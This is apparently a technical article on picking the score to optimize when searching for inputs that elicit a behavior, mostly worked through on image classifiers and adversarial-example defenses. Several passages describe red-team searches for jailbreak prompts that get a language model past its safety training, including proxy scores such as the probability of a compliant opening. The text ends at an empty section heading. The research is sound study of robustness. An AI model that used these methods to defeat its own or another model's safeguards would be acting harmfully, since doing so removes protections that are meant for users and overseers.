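# Choosing the objective when searching for inputs that elicit a model behavior

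## What it means to search for an input that elicits a behavior

Behavior elicitation is the search for an input that makes a trained AI model behave in a chosen way. The search changes the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, while the model stays fixed. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use such searches to see what a network responds to. Robustness researchers use them to learn how small a change to an input can flip a model's decision. Red teams, who attack a system to find its faults before someone else does, look for prompts that get past a model's safety training. A computer does most of the searching, and it can only search for inputs that raise a number. The researcher therefore has to express "shows the behavior" as a number, and much of what the search finds depends on the number chosen.

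Suppose a researcher wants an image that represents "dog" to an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* describes the usual procedure for making one. The researcher starts from random noise, works out how each pixel would have to change for the network to respond more strongly, changes the pixels a little, and repeats. Without further constraints, this mostly produces noise and fine repeating patterns that the network responds to strongly but in which a person sees no dog.

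With a language model, the target may be a sentence. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) defines string elicitation as finding a prompt after which the model produces exactly a given string.

Often, though, the exact words don't matter. A red team that wants to know whether a model will give a harmful answer would accept any of a huge number of answers, so it has to describe what counts as harmful. It can do this with a rubric, which is a question about the response that a second model answers. Li and colleagues used rubrics to search for factual errors and for signs of disordered personality in a model's replies.

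In theory a suitable input nearly always exists, at least if the input need not be text. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that GPT-style transformers, for all but a negligible set of weights, can produce any output from some input. The inputs in the proof are sequences of continuous vectors, most of which correspond to no text, and the proof gives no practical way to find the right one. Text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) calls trying every prompt impractical for prompts longer than one token.

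### The numbers a model produces

The model's own output is the obvious source of a score. A classifier's last layer gives each class an unnormalized number called a logit. Suppose the logits are 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car". The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three values.

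A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. For "dog" it is about −0.41. The highest possible value is zero, which means certainty, and each tenfold drop in probability lowers the log-probability by about 2.3.

A language model works similarly, with tokens in place of classes. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that has read "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so "that" comes up about 8 times in 100. Either way, the model adds the chosen token to the text and computes probabilities for the next one.

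The probability of a longer string is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. In the same example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Log-probabilities are added instead, so the log-probability of "all the" is −0.82 + (−0.26) = −1.08. This makes long strings easier to compute with, since twenty tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 10^−20 but a log-probability of about −46.

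### The four choices in a search

Searching for an input that elicits a behavior involves four choices. The target behavior is what the researcher is trying to get the model to do. The score, or objective, is the number the search is meant to raise by changing the input. A loss is a score with the sign reversed, so the search is meant to lower it. The search method is the procedure that proposes new inputs. The judge decides at the end whether the behavior appeared.

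| | An image of "dog" | A given sentence | A harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target behavior | An image that shows what the classifier takes a dog to be | The model outputs the sentence word for word | The model gives real help with something harmful |
| Typical score | Logit or probability of "dog" | Log-probability of the sentence | Log-probability of a compliant opening, or a judge's rating |
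| Typical search method | Gradient steps on pixels | Token substitution, or a trained prompt-writing model | Token substitution, sampling, or a trained prompt-writing model |
| Judge | A person who looks at the image | A comparison of two strings | A classifier, a language model or a person |

Search methods differ mainly in how they use the score. For an image, a program can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the score fastest, and adjust the pixels in that direction. Tokens don't allow small changes, so some methods use the gradient only to suggest which tokens to swap, then run the model to see which swap raises the score. Sampling and selection needs no gradient. Li and colleagues, for instance, draw 25 candidate prompts and keep the highest-scoring one. A researcher can also train a second language model to write the prompts, with the score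 as its reward. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the prompt-writing model produces 16 attempts for each of 96 unwanted behaviors, a classifier scores the target model's answers, and training favors the attempts that scored higher.

For language models, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, put the whole problem into one formula. A utility function *U* assigns a number to every possible continuation *Y*, and the task is to find, among the allowed prompts, the prompt *x* with the highest expected utility:

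$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,U(Y)\,]$$

If *U* is 1 for the target sentence and 0 for any other output, *J* is the probability that the model produces that sentence. If *U* is a judge's verdict on harm, *J* is the share of sampled answers that the judge would mark as harmful. The formula doesn't specify where *U* comes from, and it doesn't make *J* any easier to increase.

### Why the score is nearly always a stand-in

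*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on why progress in this field is hard to measure, compares attacks on image classifiers with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the change to the image is small and the predicted class is wrong, which a program can check. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers have optimized proxies, such as the probability that the answer opens with a compliant phrase. Using a model to judge harmfulness shifts the difficulty to the judge, because such models judge less well than people do. Many of them count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless.

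The dog image has a milder form of the same problem, because the classifier doesn't output whether a person would recognize the image as a dog.

An exact sentence looks like the exception, because the model does assign it a probability. But suppose the judge requires that greedy decoding produce the sentence, and take a target of two tokens. Prompt A gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.4, with a rival token at 0.6 in second place. Prompt B gives both tokens 0.55. The string has a probability of 0.36 after prompt A and about 0.30 after prompt B, so A scores higher. Yet greedy decoding after A picks the rival, and only B produces the target. (Once the string's probability passes one half this can't happen, since every token in it must then have more than half the probability at its position.)

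Skapars and colleagues use a loss that fits greedy decoding better. At each position, they subtract the probability of the target's token from that of the most likely token, then add up the differences. The loss is 0.2 for prompt A and 0 for prompt B. A loss of zero means that greedy decoding yields the target, ties aside, and a proof that no prompt reaches zero would show that no prompt can elicit the target.

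### Consistent objectives

The idea of a consistent objective comes from work on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which had already withstood attacks designed for them. They got past all thirteen. In several cases the earlier attack had been chasing the wrong number. Their requirement is that the loss be easy to optimize and consistent, meaning that a higher loss always makes for a strictly stronger attack. ("Loss" here is the classifier's loss, which an attacker wants to raise, so it plays the part of the score.)

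One of the thirteen defenses shows what goes wrong otherwise. It gives each class its own detector, a network that rates how well an image fits that class. In one version, the prediction is the class with the highest rating, and the defense rejects images whose highest rating is too low. The defense's inventors tested it by raising the highest rating among the wrong classes, but that score can rise without changing the prediction. Suppose the image shows a dog and the detectors give 3 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car". If an optimizer finds a change that raises every rating by 10, the ratings become 13, 11 and 10. The attacker's score has risen from 1 to 11, but the prediction is still "dog". A more powerful optimizer would only raise all three ratings further.

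The margin avoids this problem. It is the target's logit (here the detector's rating) minus the highest logit among the alternatives. For "cat" it is −2 both before and after the change, so raising all the ratings together doesn't improve it, and the prediction becomes "cat" as soon as the margin passes zero. Tramèr and colleagues raised this margin for each wrong class in turn, then raised the target's own rating to avoid rejection. The defense's accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%, though some of that drop may come from trying every class and keeping the best result rather than from the new score.

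Tramèr and colleagues also describe a weaker form of consistency, which requires only that the best possible score mean success. Log-probability meets this requirement for an exact string if some prompt makes the string certain, but the two prompts above show that it fails the stricter form. The stricter form matters more in practice because real searches stop well short of the best possible score.

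Consistency is a good reason to trust a score, but an inconsistent score can still work if checking bears it out. Another of the thirteen defenses takes a majority vote among three models. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three models' probabilities, knowing this was inconsistent with the vote. With two classes, a target class given probabilities of 0.98, 0.45 and 0.45 averages 0.63 but loses the vote, while one given 0.51, 0.51 and 0 averages 0.34 but wins. The attack still cut the defense's accuracy to 1.5%.

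The requirement is harder to apply to harmful answers. Without a formal definition of harm, a researcher can only show that a score is consistent with a particular judge, and the judge may be wrong.

### Scores that are hard to optimize and scores that are wrong

A search can fail because its score is wrong or because the score is hard to optimize. In the first case, the search raises the score but the behavior doesn't appear, as with the detectors whose outputs all rose together. In the second, high-scoring inputs exist but the search doesn't find them.

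The k-Winners-Take-All defense is a clear example of a score being hard to optimize. In each layer, the defended network keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image change which values are kept, so the score changes abruptly, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the score a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues kept the ordinary score, the negative log-probability of the true class, but changed how they maximized it by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image at each step. In the defense's original evaluation, accuracy under attack was 13.1% for a network with the defense alone and 50.0% for one also trained on adversarial examples. The new attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%, which showed that the problem had been the optimization method and not the score.

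More steps, more restarts or a different search method can help when the score is right but hard to optimize, but if the score is wrong, they only find inputs that score higher.

The two requirements often conflict. A score of 1 when the model says the sentence and 0 when it doesn't is about as faithful to the target as a score can be, but almost every prompt gets 0, so the search can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes the same conflict in training, where researchers care about the number of errors but usually optimize cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the right answer) because it gives more useful gradients. The paper's own task can end in success, a fallback or an error. An expected reward that values the fallback between success and an error encodes the right preferences but can be hard to optimize, so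 the paper instead maximizes a weighted sum of the log-probability of success and the log-probability of avoiding an error.

When a search ends with a high score but the model doesn't show the behavior, the score is a poor measure of that behavior. A low score is harder to interpret, because the search may have been too weak or no input may elicit the behavior. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes a way to distinguish these cases by using brute force to find prompts that make a model emit a rare string, then running the search method over the same set of prompts. If the method misses a solution that is known to exist, it is too weak for its failures elsewhere to count as evidence that a model is robust.

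## Working out what each score rewards before using it

A researcher can catch some unsuitable scores before running a search. The target's logit, probability, log-probability and margin depend only on the model's logits, so their formulas show which changes to the logits raise each score, and their gradients show how much a small change affects it at each stage of a search.

### Formulas and gradients

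Let $z_t$ be the target's logit and $z_k$ the logit of any class $k$. The four scores are:

$$\text{logit} = z_t \qquad\qquad \text{probability} = p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

$$\text{log-probability} = z_t - \log \sum_k e^{z_k} \qquad\qquad \text{margin} = z_t - \max_{j \neq t} z_j$$

The term subtracted in the log-probability is the log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. In the earlier example, with logits of 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car", it is 2.408.

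The derivative of the target's probability with respect to its logit is $p_t - p_t^2 = p_t(1-p_t)$. The logit of another class $j$ appears only in the softmax denominator, and the derivative with respect to it is $-p_t p_j$. Dividing both by $p_t$ gives the derivatives of the log-probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) gives the full algebra.

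| Score | Gradient for the target's own logit | Gradient for another class's logit | Values for dog, cat, car at (2, 1, 0) | Where it goes flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Nowhere |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | −p × (the other's probability) | 0.223, −0.163, −0.060 | p near 0 and p near 1 |
| Log-probability | 1 − p | −(the other's probability) | 0.335, −0.245, −0.090 | p near 1 |
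| Margin | 1 | −1 for the highest rival, 0 for the rest | 1, −1, 0 | Nowhere |

"Nowhere" applies only to this last step, from logits to score. Earlier layers can still flatten the gradient, as they do in some of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked.

A search changes pixels or tokens, not logits, so it needs the gradient with respect to the input $x$. The chain rule supplies it: multiply each logit's own gradient by the matching entry in the table and add up the results. For the log-probability this comes to

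$$\nabla_x \log p_t = \sum_{k \neq t} p_k \,(\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_k)$$

The gradient of the target's log-probability is a sum over its rivals. Each rival contributes the direction that raises the target's logit relative to its own, weighted by the rival's probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the same sum for the gradient of the probability, multiplied by $p_t$. The two gradients therefore always point the same way and differ only in length. If a search rescales every step to a fixed length and its score has no other terms, it follows the same path with either gradient until rounding errors make the paths diverge.

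The gradient's length matters once the search adds another term to the score, such as a penalty for noisy pixels, or averages gradients over several inputs. With the probability as the score, the gradient from an input on which the target is unlikely then has almost no effect. Lerma and Lucas saw this difference in attribution, which uses gradients to work out which parts of an image a score depends on. Probability and log-probability gave nearly identical heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at a single image, but visibly different ones with RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of images. The extra factor of $p_t$ would explain why.

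### Where the scores go flat

The gradient of the probability is small when the probability is near 0 or 1. If a search starts from noise and the target's probability is 0.001, the gradient with respect to the target's logit is about 0.001 for the probability and 0.999 for the log-probability. A search that uses the raw gradient of the probability may barely move at first, even though nothing is wrong with the input or the model.

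When the model is almost certain, the probability and its logarithm are both nearly flat. Cai gives the example of a photograph of an axolotl that an image classifier, ResNet-18, identifies with a probability above 1 − 10^−15. A heatmap computed from the probability fails to highlight the animal because the gradient is nearly zero, while one computed from the logit highlights it. Taking the logarithm would not have helped, because the gradient of the log probability scales with 1 − p, which is below 10^−15.

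The cross-entropy loss for a class is the negative log of that class's probability p, so its gradient with respect to the class's logit also has size 1 − p. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the search moves toward a class or away from one. Suppose a classifier is almost certain that an image shows a dog, with logits of 20, 0 and 0. A search toward "cat" lowers the cross-entropy for "cat", whose probability is about 2 × 10^−9. Since 1 − p is nearly 1, the gradient stays strong until the classifier is confident of "cat", by which time the search has succeeded. A search away from "dog", toward no particular class, instead raises the cross-entropy for "dog". In that case 1 − p is about 4 × 10^−9, so the search has almost no gradient to follow from its first step.

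*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) studies searches toward a chosen class. While the classifier is still confident in the original class, the cross-entropy gradient is roughly the difference between two logit gradients, so each step raises the target's logit and lowers the original's. Once the target's probability passes 0.9, the paper treats the gradient as zero, which is a simplification because a tenth of its full strength remains at 0.9.

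They then ran searches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against another classifier, ResNet-50, with every step the same size. Cross-entropy took 55 steps on average to change the prediction to the target, the target's logit alone took 80, and a version of the margin took 95. The counts varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 28 to 52 steps. Cross-entropy reached the target class fastest but could not push far beyond it, whereas maximizing the logit kept raising it. This difference matters to an attacker who wants an example that survives a defense or also fools another model.

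Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show the opposite problem. They ran a standard attack, which raises the cross-entropy of the correct class, on a published classifier of small images. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack was ineffective. They then divided all the logits by a constant (10, 100 or 1,000), which changes none of the classifier's decisions, and the same attack measured its robustness much more accurately. The toy logits (2, 1, 0) show why scale matters, since multiplying them by 10 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the probability of "dog" from 0.665 to 0.99995, which cuts 1 − p from 0.335 to 0.00005. The margin's gradient doesn't vanish in this way, but the margin also changes with the scale of the logits, so some robustness tests rescale it.

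### The same edits under all four scores

Gradients describe small steps. Larger edits to the same three logits make it easier to see what each score counts as progress toward "dog".

| Edit | Logits (dog, cat, car) | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | −0.408 | 1 |
| Raise "dog" by 1 | (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.844 | −0.170 | 2 |
| Lower both others by 1 | (2, 0, −1) | 2 | 0.844 | −0.170 | 2 |
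| Lower only "cat" by 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.787 | −0.240 | 2 |
| Add 5 to all three | (7, 6, 5) | 7 | 0.665 | −0.408 | 1 |

The logit is highest by far after the last edit, which leaves the classifier exactly as confident in "dog" as before. It doesn't change after either of the edits that lower the rival logits, although both make the classifier more confident.

The probability and the log-probability rank any set of inputs in the same order, because the logarithm increases with the probability. Raising the "dog" logit by 1 increases either score by the same amount as lowering both rival logits by 1. Lowering only the "cat" logit by 1 increases them less, and adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

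The margin gives the same value, 2, to all three edits that help. Once "cat" has dropped level with "car", lowering "cat" further raises the probability but not the margin. With many classes, a target can have a positive margin and a very low probability. If it leads 999 tied rivals by 1, its margin is 1 but its probability is 0.3%. The classifier still outputs the target because the margin is positive. A probability above one half would guarantee that output but isn't necessary for it.

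Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether the objective should reward lowering the scores of other classes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early paper on making images that represent a class, used logits because a search can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores, and the paper was only about the chosen class. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses logits because a high probability may only mean that the other logits are low.

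Conversely, raising one class's logit can raise other logits even more. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of the hartebeest, an antelope. An image made to raise the "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the "impala" logit too, possibly to a higher value, because the two animals look alike. In the toy example, a change from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 4, 3) raises the "dog" logit by 1 but lowers its probability to 0.21 and changes the prediction to "cat". The survey recommends using the probability or its logarithm when the aim is to show what is unique to a class.

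Logits and probabilities are each the right score for a different purpose. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) maps which parts of a photograph of an elephant count for or against each of three kinds of elephant. The maps for the three logits look similar because the animals share most of their features. The maps for the probabilities differ, and they single out the ears, which separate one kind from the others. Someone who wants to know what the network treats as evidence for an elephant needs the logit maps, while someone who wants to know why it chose one kind over another needs the probability maps. Which score makes the better picture is a separate question, and the answer also depends on the search.

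Cai proposes adding the logit and the log-probability together. The logit keeps the gradient from vanishing for the axolotl, and the log-probability stops the heatmap for a cat from highlighting a dog in the same photograph, as the logit's heatmap did. On the toy edits, the sum is 2.83 for raising "dog" and 1.83 for lowering both rivals, so it separates two edits that the log-probability can't. But adding 5 to all three logits gives 6.59, the highest sum of any edit, so for a search the combined score keeps the logit's main weakness.

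### Why classifier training doesn't fix a logit's level

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged even if that number, $g(x)$, is different for every input:

$$\frac{e^{z_t + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{z_t}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_k e^{z_k}} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_t$$

This property is called shift-invariance, and the margin has it too. Any other differentiable score is shift-invariant if its gradients over all the logits always sum to zero. In the table above, this is true of every score except the logit.

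Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which depends only on the probabilities. Training therefore shapes the differences between logits but not their overall level. Two networks can assign the same probabilities to every image and still rank two images differently by their "dog" logits.

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to all of a network's logits leaves its predictions, its loss and the gradient of its loss unchanged, but changes the gradient of every individual logit by $\nabla_x g$. Because $g$ can be anything, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that a single logit's gradient need not contain any information about how the classifier decides.

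In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed its activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original. But when they used Grad-CAM with the logits to locate a soccer ball, a maze and a dog, the heatmaps highlighted the top-left corner each time. Heatmaps made from the probabilities didn't change. Further training wouldn't remove the alteration, because the added number doesn't affect the loss. A search for inputs that raise this network's "dog" logit would tend to fill the corner with whatever activates that layer.

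That network was built deliberately, and ordinary training might produce nothing so extreme, but there is some evidence that the level also varies with the image in ordinary networks. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to reconstruct a photograph from a classifier's logits, then added a constant to all of the logits and reconstructed it again. For a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the shift mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. Changing the brightness of the original photograph also shifted this classifier's logits. The effects were weaker in a classifier with standard training. The level can therefore carry information about how an image looks, even though training doesn't require it to. When a search maximizes a raw logit,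 some of the gain in score may come from changes in contrast or sharpness that don't raise the probability the classifier assigns to the target.

Logits can still be useful in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared logits with probabilities across families of attribution methods. Methods that add up gradients along a path of images did better with logits, and logits also helped simpler gradient methods locate the right region. Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities. Shift-invariance proves that a logit's gradient can mislead, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does so in ordinary networks.

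The same issue is more practical in language models, because their developers often control the level of the logits deliberately. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) describes how logits can grow until rounding errors destabilize training. These errors mean that shift-invariance, which is exact in algebra, can fail on a computer. If one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128, the first token has a probability of 0.142, but if the computer rounds 128.5 to 128, the probability drops to 0.091.

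Raw logits can't be compared between two models, and even two prompts to the same model may have different average logits. One remedy for the difference between prompts is centering, which subtracts the average output embedding from each output embedding (the vectors that turn the model's internal state into one logit per token). This makes the average logit zero for every prompt and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the toy example, it would turn (2, 1, 0) into (1, 0, −1).

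A more common remedy, z-loss, adds a small penalty to the training loss, typically 0.0001 times the square of the log-sum-exp. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) shows that adding the same constant to every logit changes this penalty, although it doesn't change cross-entropy or its gradient. Adding 5 to each of the toy logits raises the log-sum-exp from 2.41 to 7.41 and increases the penalty more than ninefold. If training held the log-sum-exp at exactly zero, the logit and the log-probability would be equal. But the penalty is applied only to training text, and a search may well end up with prompts that look nothing like that text.

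A third remedy changes the logits. Stollenwerk and colleagues describe soft-capping, which passes each logit through a smooth function that by default keeps it between −30 and 30. The Gemma 2 models use soft-capping. A logit of 60 becomes 28.9, and its gradient shrinks to 7% of its original size. In such a model, the logit also saturates unless the researcher reads it before the cap.

### Reading a logit as a density

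If training leaves the level open, it is puzzling that searches on raw logits produce recognizable images at all. One possible answer is that the level says something about how typical the image is. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, propose to read a classifier's logits as a description of images and labels together. The joint density of an image $x$ and a label $y$, which says how common that combination is, is then

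$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{C}$$

where $C$ is an unknown constant that makes the total over all images and labels equal 1. Summing over the labels gives the density of the image itself, and dividing one by the other gives back the ordinary softmax. In logarithms:

$$\underbrace{z_y(x)}_{\log p(x,y)\, +\, \log C} = \underbrace{\log p(y \mid x)}_{\text{log-probability}} + \underbrace{\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}_{\log p(x)\, +\, \log C}$$

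The log-probability measures how sure the classifier is of the label given the image. The log-sum-exp, which is the logit minus the log-probability, measures how typical the image is, up to a constant that doesn't affect the search.

For the toy logits the equation reads 2 = −0.408 + 2.408. Adding 5 to all of them gives 7 = −0.408 + 7.408. On this reading, the image's density has risen by a factor of e^5, or about 148, while its label is no more certain. The two edits that had the same effect on the log-probability have opposite effects on the log-sum-exp. Raising "dog" by 1 increases it to 3.170, making the image more typical, while lowering both rivals by 1 reduces it to 2.170, making the image less typical. The logit's apparent fault may therefore be an advantage under the density reading, since a search on the logit looks for an image that is both typical and clearly a dog.

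The reading assumes that the level of the logits tracks how common an image is, but ordinary classifier training gives no reason to expect this. Adding any $g(x)$ to all the logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged but changes the implied density. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained their network on both the usual cross-entropy for the label and a term that raises the log-sum-exp on real images relative to images sampled from the model. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses the same two-part training.

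Even then the density was only roughly right. Grathwohl and colleagues tested whether it was higher for images of the kind the network had trained on than for images from elsewhere. In pairs with one image of each kind, the density was higher for the familiar kind between 65% and 75% of the time, depending on where the other images came from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

For a classifier without this extra training, Srinivas and Fleuret found that the implied density was obviously wrong, because it was higher for images with added noise than for the real images. They then tested whether improving the density also improves the logit gradients. They trained versions of the same network with the density pushed toward or away from the real data, searched for images that raised a class's logit, and had a separately trained classifier label the results. It recognized the intended class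 in 59% of images from the ordinary network, 73% from the one with the improved density and 16% from the one with the worsened density.

This supports the idea that a logit's gradient depends on the implied density. However, a network trained only to keep its gradients small reached 80%, even though its training didn't explicitly fit a density. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that it learned one anyway. Alternatively, smoother gradients may simply produce cleaner images.

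Srinivas and Fleuret also assume that all classes are equally common, which lets them treat a logit as the log-density of images within a class. A search for a single class doesn't need this assumption, because the class's overall frequency is a constant that doesn't depend on the image. The density reading is less useful for a language model, because multiplying the model's token probabilities already gives the probability of the prompt, and ordinary training doesn't make the log-sum-exp match that probability.

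Nguyen and colleagues describe an image search in which each step combines a move that raises $\log p(y \mid x)$ with a move that raises $\log p(x)$, each with its own weight. By the equation, a search on the raw logit gives both moves equal weight and takes $p(x)$ from the classifier, which was not trained to model it. A researcher can instead raise $\log p(y \mid x)$ and get $p(x)$ from a model trained on real images.

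## Generating an image that represents a class

The usual advice for generating an image of what a classifier takes a dog to be is to maximize the "dog" logit. *Feature Visualization* recommends logits over probabilities because they gave better-looking images, and it offers two explanations. The standard one, described earlier, is that maximizing the probability lets the search suppress rival classes, removing signs of cats and cars instead of adding signs of a dog. The other is that the softmax is hard to optimize through, in which case probability would be a sound measure of success but its gradient would guide the search poorly.

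Maximizing the log-probability instead of the probability can help distinguish the two explanations. The log-probability rewards suppressing rival classes just as much, but it has a stronger gradient at the start of a search from noise. Taking the logarithm should therefore help if the problem is optimization, but not if it is suppression.

The article reports that a remedy of this kind, borrowed from work on adversarial examples, worked no better than optimizing raw probabilities. It describes the remedy as optimizing the log-sum-exp of the logits, which it calls equivalent to optimizing the softmax. That can't be literally right, because the log-sum-exp is the same whichever class the search targets. The intended objective is presumably the log-probability, which is the logit minus the log-sum-exp. If so, the result favors the suppression explanation, but only weakly, because the article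 reports it informally, without figures, and because an optimizer that rescales its steps, as many do, would hide most of the difference between the probability and its logarithm.

According to the article, a very strong image prior fixes this problem whatever its cause, and probabilities are then a principled thing to optimize. An image prior is anything that steers the search toward images resembling real ones, from a penalty on noisy pixels to a trained image generator.

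### The argument for log-probability

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues explains what "principled" could mean here. It treats the search as a way of drawing samples from the joint distribution of images and labels. A standard sampling method, simplified by leaving out the step that rejects bad moves, then gives this rule for changing the image $x$ at step $t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \text{noise of size } \epsilon_3$$

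The two gradients are the weighted moves described earlier, one toward the class and one toward a realistic image, and the noise keeps the results varied. The gradient toward the class is that of the log-probability, and the gradient of the logit or the probability cannot replace it.

Many published methods are special cases. With $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ at zero, the search treats every image as equally likely and produces the familiar noise. A Gaussian prior turns the second term into a penalty on extreme pixel values. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) writes that version as maximizing $\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ and describes the results as mostly gray images with a few edges and patches of color, which often look unnatural. One reason may be that the penalty shrinks the image slightly toward gray at every step, even after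 the classifier becomes nearly certain and the gradient of the log-probability fades.

The survey supports the optimization explanation. It suggests that probabilities have a bad reputation because their gradient, which is multiplied by the probability itself, is badly behaved, not because they depend on the other classes. It also reports that the log-probability worked well in earlier experiments with a learned prior.

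The argument depends on the premise that the researcher wants samples. Most of the methods the survey covers add no noise, so they climb toward a single peak, which may be what someone wants if they are looking for the most extreme case of "dog". The logit images in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, made with three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, showed the overall structure of the class and not just local texture. That is good evidence that logits work, but it doesn't show that they work better than log-probabilities.

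### A comparison on 3D shapes

*DAM* (Tan, 2024) tested all three scores on a classifier of point clouds, sets of points that trace an object's surface. The classifier sorts shapes into 40 kinds, such as airplanes and vases, and is right 89.2% of the time. The prior is a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random points and removes noise over 250 steps. At each step, the search also nudges the points toward a higher score.

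| Score | Recognized by the classifier | Modified inception score (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Chamfer distance (lower is better) | Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | Combined measure (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 1.049 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 134.69 | 4.01 |
| Probability | 99.7% | 1.134 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 142.26 | 4.83 |
| Log-probability | 61.5% | 1.781 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 133.97 | 5.68 |

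The Fréchet distance compares a network's internal activations for generated and real shapes, while the Chamfer and earth mover's distances compare the positions of the points. The modified inception score is meant to measure how representative and varied the shapes are, and its minimum is 1. The combined measure is the inception score minus the average logarithm of the Fréchet and Chamfer distances.

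Log-probability does worst by a wide margin at producing a shape that the classifier recognizes, but best on every other measure, which is why Tan chose it. In the example pictures, the airplanes made with logits have more stray points, and those made with probabilities are malformed.

The inception score deserves some suspicion. It averages how much the classifier's predictions differ between pairs of generated shapes. If the pairs came from different classes, a search that succeeds 99.7% of the time ought to score very high, so the pairs probably come from the same class. In that case the score is at its minimum when the classifier gives every airplane the same confident prediction, and it rises when some of the airplanes look like something else. Part of log-probability's lead would then come from its failures. Tan's tests of other design choices show a similar pattern. Two variants with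 success rates of 95% and 89% had inception scores of 1.16 and 1.36, while two with rates of 6% and 18% scored 1.60 and 1.53. (A fifth variant, at 9%, scored only 1.21.)

Log-probability also does best on the three distances, which don't have this flaw, though its lead over the logit in earth mover's distance is tiny. But the diffusion model receives the class label as an input, so it would produce something like an airplane even without guidance from a score. A score that pushes the model less will tend to leave the shapes more realistic. The gradients of the three scores differ in length, so at the same guidance strength they push by different amounts, which may explain some of the gap between the scores.

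The comparison still shows that the best score depends on what the researcher wants the image for. It is weaker evidence for deciding between the two explanations. Log-probability beat probability on realism, as the optimization explanation predicts, but it did far worse at getting the classifier to recognize the shape, which is what both scores measure.

### Reconstructing faces from a classifier

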